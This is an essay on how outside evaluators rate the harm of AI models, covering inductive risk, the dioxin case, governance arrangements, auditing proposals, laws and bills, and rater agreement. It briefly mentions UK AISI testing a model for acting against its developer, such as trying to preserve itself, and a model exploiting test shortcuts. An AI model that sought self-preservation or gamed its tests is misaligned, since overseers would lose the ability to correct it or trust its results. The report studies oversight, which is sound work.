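Rudner had already answered the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The difficulty is real because errors in the estimate can change decisions. If the evidence in the AI example actually supports a probability of 0.5%, both developers should go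 ahead.

Jeffrey also conceded that his proposal would be hard to carry out. This may be the bigger problem for AI, because evaluators can rarely give a defensible probability for the harms that worry them most, such as biological attacks.

### Values in the data

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists already take on inductive risk when they choose a method and when they classify their data, long before anybody accepts a hypothesis or reports a probability.

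Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats given dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists re-examined the study's slides of rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings gave different results. The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. Their reading led the state of Maine to relax its regulation.

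A pathologist who treats every doubtful slide as free of cancer may make dioxin look too safe and so harm public health, while one who treats them all as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally help, because errors would then tend to be spread evenly across the dose groups. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the doubtful cases were among them.

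People who grade AI tests also face doubtful cases. Suppose six of the 40 answers the biology group marked as sound left out a detail, such as a temperature, that an expert would fill in without thinking but a novice might not know. The group could report 40 sound answers or 34. METR's reviewers faced a similar choice over the shortcuts that GPT-5.4 exploited.

So even a test finding involves some inductive risk. But the biology group can avoid choosing between 40 and 34 by reporting 34 clear successes and six doubtful ones, and describing what was missing from the six.

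### How far careful wording can go

Betz uses this kind of answer to defend the value-free ideal in general. He accepts that scientists who insist on making unhedged claims under uncertainty have to decide which errors to risk. But he argues that they can instead give a range, show how the result changes with the method, or say what follows from a given assumption. He imagines a frank scientist who tells politicians which consequences of a policy are possible and which she can rule out, then lets them decide how much risk to accept. If a claim is still too uncertain, she can keep weakening it until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns.

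His real example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors might say only that a process is poorly understood. As understanding improves, they can say whether something will rise or fall, then give an order of magnitude, then a range. They give a full probability distribution only at the highest level. The biology group could use the same approach. If it knew that the model raises a novice's chance of success but not by how much, it could say so.

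In a passage that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so deciding that it is accurate enough is another moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can always weaken a claim until the remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

Betz seems right about this, but a claim weak enough to be safe may also be useless. "This model could possibly help somebody start an outbreak" is true of almost any capable model, so a developer would learn nothing from it. Betz acknowledges the worry that very careful advice might lead to worse decisions, though he says the critics who raise it haven't provided detailed evidence.

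Other critics focus on the form advice must take. Stephen John argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC does not avoid the need to "translate" claims. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele revives Rudner's conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Their concern applies directly to a developer that wants a score out of ten. Unless the developer's form allows an answer of "six or seven", an evaluator torn between the two has to pick one, and the sensible choice depends on whether overstating or understating the danger would do more damage.

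### Assessing risks and managing them

American regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means working out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the overall risk is. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk, taking into account costs, politics and other considerations.

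The council wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between assessment and management, but it did not want them to put assessors and managers in separate organisations. It accepted that assessors sometimes have to make choices that science cannot settle, and it recommended written guidelines to make those choices more consistent.

Critics nevertheless question how useful the distinction is. In *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of dioxin research, Douglas argues that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free, and that regulation must change to reflect this.

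The dispute over safe doses of dioxin shows what Douglas means. The Dow study found no significant increase in liver tumours at its lowest dose. But she points out that it had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% increase. The lowest dose may have been harmless, or the study may have been too small to show the harm. Toxicologists who assume that dioxin has a safe dose will tend to support looser limits than those who assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. This choice is part of assessment, yet it strongly influences what the managers decide. Larger studies would reduce the uncertainty, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

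Brian MacGillivray rejects the argument from inductive risk, at least for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to him in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. They concede that he defeats some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Current risk management standards still make this distinction. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which analysts estimate the likelihood and consequences of a harm before a separate decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The criteria for that decision are set during initial planning. Setting them first is a good idea whatever one thinks about values in science, because a developer then has a harder time relaxing them after an inconvenient result.

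Douglas's criticism gives assessors a strong reason to disclose their choices, but it doesn't follow that they should also take over the managers' job. Having to judge doubtful slides doesn't give a toxicologist the right to decide how much cancer a state should tolerate.

### "Evidence, not verdicts"

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against stated requirements. Their first principle is that findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Legislators would decide which risks and uses need checking, standards bodies would set the requirements, verifiers would check systems against them, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on the findings. Verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks call for government intervention, partly because people might accuse them of imposing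 an ideology.

Despite its name, the principle allows a verifier to say whether a system meets the requirements and to publish the overall result, which most people would probably call a verdict. But somebody else chooses the requirements. If a law said that no more than 5% of novices may complete a certain set of tasks with a model's help, an evaluator could find that a model exceeds the limit without having any opinion on whether 5% is the right limit.

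Inductive risk remains even here. If the evaluator's best estimate is 4% but the true rate could easily be 7%, whether the model passes depends on how sure the evaluator has to be. Kalkar and colleagues want the standards body to define how evaluators should treat uncertainty, along with the test methods. The standards body seems the right place to settle this. It could require, for example, 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. They ask for value choices to be explicit because they think no institution can guarantee value-free evaluation.

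The main weakness of the proposal is that many of the bodies it needs do not exist yet or have no mandate to do this work. For now, an evaluator who declines to give a verdict often leaves the decision to the developer. An evaluator who checks a model against the developer's threshold is applying the developer's values, and should at least say that the threshold is the developer's.

### Harm scores with stated assumptions

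The table shows how the four things a developer may ask for fare under these arguments.

| Request | If researchers should leave values to others | Where inductive risk enters | Under "evidence, not verdicts" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test finding | Acceptable | Doubtful cases, which the evaluator can list separately | Acceptable |
| Risk estimate | Acceptable as a factual claim | Assumptions about attackers and defences | Acceptable if there is a reliable method |
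| Harm score | Acceptable only if the evaluator does not choose the values behind the scale | The same assumptions, and rounding to a grade | Acceptable if somebody else has defined the scale |
| Acceptability judgement | Not acceptable | How sure to be before giving the verdict | Acceptable only as a finding that the model meets or fails somebody else's requirement |

Betz would relax some of these limits. In his view, a scientist can even recommend a policy without giving up the value-free ideal, if the recommendation has the form "given these values, this policy is advisable". The scientist is then claiming only that the policy follows from the values, and a reader with different values can ignore the recommendation. Betz notes that Douglas favours the same approach, so both sides of the debate seem to allow a harm score with stated assumptions.

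Suppose an evaluator expects misuse of a model to cause two deaths and $10 million in theft each year. If a death counts as $5 million, the total harm is $20 million. If it counts as $20 million, the total is $50 million. On a scale where grade 4 covers everything from $10 million to $100 million, the model gets a 4 either way. The evaluator can report the grade and add that it is the same for both values of a death. With ten deaths, the totals would be $60 million and $210 million, which fall in different grades. The evaluator should then report both grades and state which value of a death leads to each.

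The objection that the evaluator is choosing values for other people doesn't apply to a score like this. But the evaluator has to know the assumptions behind it, and an expert who gives a model six out of ten by intuition can't list them. The assumptions also have to be reported with the score. If the developer writes only "external experts rated this model 4" in its system card, readers will take the score as the experts' own opinion of how dangerous the model is.

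Stating assumptions doesn't make them reasonable. A developer could ask for a score that assumes few attackers and excellent safeguards, and the evaluator could truthfully report a low score under those assumptions. It is better for the evaluator to also calculate the score under more pessimistic assumptions and show the arithmetic so that readers can put in their own numbers.

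## How much judgement outside evaluators give today

The table lists the main ways developers and outside evaluators divide the work of judging harm, starting with the one that leaves outsiders the least to judge.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders produce | Who judges the danger | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders test, staff rate severity | Model outputs and data | The developer | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
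| Outsiders measure and interpret | Test findings, with an explanation of what they mean | The developer, with the outsiders' explanation to go on | The UK government's AI Security Institute |
| Outsiders review a risk claim | Agreement or disagreement with the developer's claim | The developer, then the reviewer | METR's reviews for Anthropic |
| Auditors check claims against a standard | A conclusion, and how sure the auditor is of it | Mostly whoever wrote the standard | Proposed in January 2026 |
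| Outsiders grade companies uninvited | A score for each company | The outsiders, though they grade practices instead of models | The AI Safety Index |

None of these jobs involves an outsider scoring a whole model's potential damage at its developer's request, which is what the biology group's developer wanted. The closest is clinicians' grading of the harm in single chatbot replies, which is much narrower. Embedded assessors, who began work in autumn 2026, could do any of these jobs except the uninvited grading.

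### Outsiders test, staff rate the severity

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their methods, but only its own staff rated harm. The Future of Life Institute describes this arrangement based on Google's technical report and the company's answers to a survey. Google chose civil society groups and commercial firms for their expertise in cybersecurity, weapons, autonomous AI systems or risks to society. It paid them for their time and did not name them. The testers' methods ranged from questioning the model by hand to running automated tests.

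The testers handed over their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of the harm under the company's existing safety frameworks and Critical Capability Levels (thresholds for dangerous abilities), and wrote internal reports.

Keeping the ratings in-house has some advantages. Staff can apply one scale to every tester's results, and they know which safeguards the released model will have. At least some of the testers used Gemini with its safety filters switched off, so they could not judge how often a dangerous answer would reach the public.

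The company that wants to release the model also decides how serious its faults are. Suppose the biology group finds eight answers that would help a poisoner, and company staff rate all eight as minor because the filters would block them. The staff may be right. But if the filters later turn out to be easy to bypass, nobody outside the company will know that the testers and the staff disagreed about the answers.

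A developer could fix much of this with little effort by showing testers the ratings and publishing any disagreement. The testers would only have to object when a rating seemed to be based on a misreading of their results, and would not have to rate anything themselves.

Some developers may do even less than Google. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' models in 2025 and found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai, another Chinese company, reported working on "general safety issues" with an academy under China's industry ministry, but it is hard to tell from that phrase whether the academy reached any conclusions.

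### Saying what a result means

UK AISI compares a model's test results with the performance of people or of other leading models, because a score such as 70% on a set of biology questions means little by itself. The people may be experts or novices, depending on who would cause the harm. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the institute also tries to word its requests to the model as a novice would, for example by copying them from recordings of real novices. It could then report that a model is better than a novice with internet access at working out why an experiment failed. A developer can learn much more from this comparison than from a percentage, though it is still not a claim about how much damage the model could cause.

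Interpretation also means working out why a model did something. The Future of Life Institute reports that UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it would act against its developer's wishes, such as trying to preserve itself. UK AISI checked its results by changing key features of the test environment. Misbehaviour that appears only when a test contains some unrealistic detail is much less worrying than misbehaviour that appears whatever the details are.

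The institute has to make judgements before it writes anything down. Its pilot approach has three tiers of testing:

1. Automated tests, which take a few days.
2. One to two weeks of work that includes testing by hand, if the automated tests suggest a relevant increase in a dangerous ability.
3. Several weeks of expert red-teaming, and possibly an uplift study, if the increase is large or the findings are concerning.

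Someone therefore has to decide what counts as concerning after a few days of automated tests, which the institute considers the least accurate. If they set the threshold too high, the expert work never happens and the final report looks reassuring. The institute lists this as an open problem. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and against treating a weak result in one area of hacking as evidence about the others, because performance varies widely between them.

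UK AISI wants to go further. It has begun defining capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that should trigger action, and wants to specify in advance which test results would count as crossing each one. Setting a threshold is a value judgement, and a government institute has more right to make it than a university group because it answers to elected ministers.

A university group can still do the comparisons. If the biology group knows how novices and specialists perform on its 50 tasks, it can say whether the model performs more like a novice or a specialist, and leave the developer or a government to decide whether that level of ability is too dangerous.

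### Reviewing the developer's own estimate

When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it starts from a claim the company has made and considers whether the evidence supports it. This is a judgement about harm, because a reviewer who agrees that a risk is low has also judged the risk.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the law should require such reviews. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, quotes the proposal. The reviewer would publish answers to these questions:

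- Does the risk report contain adequate information?
- Is its analysis rigorous?
- Were the cuts in the public version appropriate, and how much do they matter?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, especially the overall level of each risk?

Evaluators would also examine the models, gather information about the safeguards, and give their own assessment of each risk.

It usually takes less evidence to disagree with an estimate than to produce one. Suppose a developer estimates a one in a thousand chance each year that its model will help somebody start an outbreak, assuming that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. The biology group tests the filters and finds that they block only 90%. Ten times as many dangerous requests would get through, so by the developer's own reasoning the chance is closer to one in a hundred. The group can say that the estimate is about ten times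 too low without knowing how many people would make such requests, because it uses the developer's figure. If that figure is also wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too, but the criticism of the filters still holds.

This suits academic researchers well, since they already criticise each other's reasoning when they review papers.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who does not dispute a claim may have checked it and found it right, or may have been unable to check it. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish between what passed, what failed, and what they could not assess because information was missing. That distinction seems essential here, because a developer can truthfully write that outside reviewers "did not dispute" an estimate they never examined.

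Vague words can also hide a disagreement. Reviewers who agree that a risk is "very low" should say what range of probabilities they count as very low, even if they cannot say where in that range the risk falls.

Outside reviewers also work from a list of risks that someone else has chosen. The June proposal covers a fixed list of risks, and an accompanying essay by Dario Amodei names four areas for compulsory testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A reviewer could answer every question correctly without considering whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

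### Conclusions with a level of assurance

Financial auditors examine a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law, and industry best practice.

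Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's claims, and consider risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

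Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests. An auditor with little access might test the filter the developer supplies and confirm the figure. An auditor with more access might also check whether the developer uses that filter on every version of the model customers can use. Both auditors could write "the claim is correct", but the second auditor's statement would be much stronger.

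An assurance level measures how sure the auditor is, not how much damage the model could do. A level 4 audit, for example, could conclude that a model is extremely dangerous. Because the level is easy to mistake for a harm score, anyone who publishes it needs to publish the audit's conclusion beside it.

The idea would still be useful for harm scores, because a grade of 4 looks the same whether it comes from two days of testing or three months of testing with full access. If the biology group has to give a grade, it could also state how much evidence supports the grade and how much of that evidence came from the developer.

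Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more freedom than Kalkar and colleagues would give verifiers. In the audit proposal, auditors can define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming that the company passes its own tests. This makes sense while there are few agreed standards, because otherwise the developer would choose the tests used to judge it. But an auditor who decides what counts as "best practice" is also deciding how much protection the public should have, and should explain the choice.

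Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond individual models. The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A severity rating for a model's answers cannot show how easily a thief could steal the model, or what the model might do inside the company before release.

Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when any of them stopped being true. A finding could lapse within days or weeks, since developers often change their models and the software around them. The same rule could apply to earlier harm judgements. If the biology group's estimate assumes a particular filter, the developer should stop quoting it after replacing the filter.

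### Grades that nobody requested

Some outsiders publish grades for AI companies without being asked. They make more judgements than any other evaluators described here, though they need no access to the models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, grades the safety policies of 12 companies. The group's researchers based 65 weighted criteria on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, they published quotations from the company's policy, their reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement.

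Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best policy on each criterion from the other companies. Companies could therefore do much better without inventing new policies.

Companies scored particularly low on defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Every company got less than 25%, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. An outside evaluator cannot report whether a model exceeds the developer's limit if the developer has not set a clear one.

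The totals depend on the weights as well as the policies. If a company scored 80% for governance and 20% for risk analysis, its total would be 50% with equal weights and 35% if risk analysis counted for three quarters. There is no correct weighting, but SaferAI publishes its reasoning in detail, so a reader who disagrees can see where the disagreement starts.

The ranking is useful evidence about what companies have promised in public, but the totals of 34% and 8% do not measure safety, and a low total does not show that a company's models are dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, that a company may not do what it has written down, and that the scoring involves subjective judgement. A company with weaker models may also have less to guard against.

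The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more topics in less detail, with 33 indicators in six domains. The institute uses published documents and a survey that it sends to companies. The survey provides some facts that no public document contains, such as how long outsiders had access to a model before release. Companies can decline to answer, and the institute often has no other evidence for the answers they give.

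Uninvited graders don't need to worry about losing access, and they can hold every company to the same criteria. SaferAI's researchers also cite evidence that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But graders who rely on public documents can say very little about how much harm a particular model could do. The people best placed to find out work for the developer or were invited in by it, and their judgements are the easiest for the developer to keep private.

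### What laws and codes require outsiders to conclude

Laws could settle some of these questions by specifying what an outside evaluator must report, but few do so precisely. The table draws on a survey of American laws and bills by Kalkar and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European code, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

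| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Is outside assessment compulsory? | What the outsider concludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | For companies that sign, with exceptions | An assessment of systemic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No | Results, and a signed statement on compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year for large developers | An audit concerning catastrophic risk assessments |
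| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026, not law | It would be, every six months for very large developers | Whether the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No | Not fixed by law |

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the code, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. A company can skip the outside assessment if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

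"Assess for systemic risk" could mean almost anything from running capability tests to fully estimating how many people a model might kill. Most evaluators will probably do something close to capability tests, since that is what they know how to do. The company would then have to estimate the number of deaths itself.

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must include the results, the limits of the audit, steps to fix any problems, whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, and a signed statement on compliance. The auditor therefore judges compliance with rules that the legislature or the company has already written. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out such an audit in California.

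SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations, which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to do so. According to Mondaq, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. This gives developers some reason to buy an audit even though it is optional. Universities could perhaps conduct these audits, since a text of the bill in GovBuddy's *SB 813* includes academic institutions in its definition of an auditor.

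The June 2026 version of the bill demanded much more of verification organizations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a verifier had to be able to confirm that a system's level of risk was "appropriate", considering the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of the harm. This was, in effect, an acceptability judgement. A state commission with members from business, academia, civil society and labour would have written the standards, but unless those standards defined "appropriate" very tightly, the verifier would have had to decide how much risk the public should accept. The legislature changed the bill before passing it, and the Government Operations Agency now runs the scheme. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says working groups will help identify safety standards.

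The wording of the federal bill leaves a different gap. An evaluator would verify that a developer is mitigating catastrophic risks, but even a developer with a weak filter is doing something to mitigate misuse. Checking that safeguards exist is a matter of fact, while checking that they are good enough requires someone to first say how much risk may remain. The bill would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which could settle this. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October 2026 that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called for a committee vote on the bill.

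A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would put more weight on a single conclusion. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator would know that "yes" might stop a release and that "no" would probably let it go ahead. This is an acute case of inductive risk, and such a law would need to specify how sure the evaluator has to be.

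The White House accord is not legally binding. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes company executives meeting President Trump at the end of September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation. A company that has promised only to work with an outside evaluator could keep that promise by paying for either a thorough audit or a few days of tests.

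Most of the American measures concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus neglects more common harms and the many organisations that use AI without building it. Connecticut is a partial exception. Its pilot programme, passed in May 2026, lets up to five verification organisations assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots.

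Making an assessment compulsory may also change how people do it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes, because companies tend to do only what they must. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A company can easily satisfy a requirement to "have an audit" with a poor one, but has less room to do so if it must answer specific questions.

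### California's plan for compulsory standards

California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts on stronger AI safety laws and report back by 16 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the result on 18 November. The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

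The report recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, run ongoing assessments, and give regulators their full findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke a verifier's licence, and should consider assigning evaluations itself so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

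State officials would make the most drastic decision, which is whether to order a developer to shut down a model at once. They could do so if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of humans losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would deal with the threat, and withdraw the order when the danger had passed.

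On paper, this is close to "evidence, not verdicts", since the verifiers would supply findings and the state would act on them. But turning a standard into a test can take a lot of judgement. If the state specified the tasks and the maximum share of novices who may complete them with a model's help, the verifier would mainly have to design a good study. If the state said only that models must not give "unreasonable" help to attackers, the verifier would have to choose the tasks, the novices and the maximum share, and so would decide most of what the standard meant.

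The recommendations have no legal force, so until a law passes, developers in California can still decide whether to have an audit. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and thinks a court challenge is more likely to stop it than an act of Congress.

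## The expertise a harm rating needs, and how far experts agree

Rating the harm of an AI model well takes at least four kinds of knowledge, whether the rater is a verifier licensed by California or a university group under contract. One person will rarely have all four.

| Kind of knowledge | What it tells the rater | Who tends to have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to test models | Whether a result reflects what the model can really do | AI evaluators |
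| The field of the harm | Whether the model's advice is correct, and whether it matters | Virologists, penetration testers, psychiatrists |
| How often attempts succeed | How many people try to do harm, and how many fail | Crime analysts, insurers, forecasters |
| What affected people experience | How bad the harm is for the people who suffer it | Patients, fraud victims, rejected job applicants |

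The university biology group can judge whether the model's laboratory advice is sound. It probably knows much less about how many people would try to misuse the advice and how many would succeed, although the expected-harm formula uses both numbers.

### What virologists expected of beginners

A trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, is a good example of expertise that didn't transfer. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

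Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked three groups how many novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

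| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The groups of forecasters were small, though, and the differences between their forecasts were not statistically significant. The trial's result depended on about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, and it provides little evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

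A virologist is still the right person to grade a model's laboratory advice. But the result raises some doubt about exercises like OpenAI's biology panel, in which specialists judged how much a model would help people far less skilled than themselves.

Good forecasters can misjudge AI progress too. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. People who test models for a living might have been less surprised.

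### Agreement beyond chance

When nobody can check a rating against the truth, researchers often check whether several raters give the same answer. The percentage of cases on which they agree is the obvious measure, but it can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance.

Suppose two raters each call 80 out of 100 chatbot replies acceptable, and they agree on 76 of the replies.

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
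| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater: acceptable | 68 | 12 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 12 | 8 |

If both had handed out their verdicts at random, they would both have said "acceptable" about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "unacceptable" about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

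kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this example, the raters agreed on 76% of the replies, but the second rater rejected only eight of the 20 that the first rejected. They mostly agreed about the harmless replies and disagreed about the harmful ones, which safety tests are meant to find.

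Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common each verdict is. If both raters had called 50 replies acceptable and still agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.52. It is therefore best to publish the full table of counts with kappa.

### Clinicians rating chatbots

Developers and researchers have done the most to measure whether specialists agree about AI safety in the area of mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

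OpenAI calls the clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement "fair" reliability but gives no figure corrected for chance. If the clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, kappa, which makes that correction, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called a fifth undesirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor.

The comparison between the two models may be more reliable than the individual ratings. A strict clinician who rates both models will tend to mark both down, so much of the strictness cancels out. This doesn't help a developer that wants to know how harmful one model is.

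A smaller study found much weaker agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models to prompts about suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. After spending 90 minutes learning a shared set of scales and practising on examples, the psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of any harm.

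Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. They counted values below 0.40 as poor agreement. The correlation was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood of harm, and it was below 0.30 for all eight qualities.

The psychiatrists disagreed less than these figures suggest. Scores typically differed from the three raters' average by about half a point. One psychiatrist's average for severity was 4.73 out of 5, so most of their scores must have been close together. When replies get similar scores, even small disagreements are large compared with the differences between replies, which lowers the correlation. The panel still couldn't reliably rank these replies by harm, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants harm scores.

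The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about ADHD. They also barely distinguished severity from likelihood, since their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91. A developer who multiplied the two scores to estimate risk would mostly be counting one general impression twice.

### A form that produced agreement

Clinicians can agree much more closely when they answer more specific questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation using a 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Their answers produced a grade in each of five areas, from "best practice"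 to "high potential for harm".

The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. All three gave the same grade in 336 of 450 cases. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

The form may explain many of these splits. The worst item sets the grade for the whole area, so two clinicians who disagree about a single sentence can give the area opposite grades. A developer that sees only the grades might think the clinicians had very different views of the whole conversation.

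All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form and employs Bentley and colleagues. The clinicians trained together and received feedback between batches. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

Language models applying the same form matched the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians matched each other, but the models caught only 77% to 85% of the cases the clinicians graded as highly harmful. This suggests that developers could automate much of the routine rating once experts have written a good form, though they would still need people to look for the serious cases the models miss.

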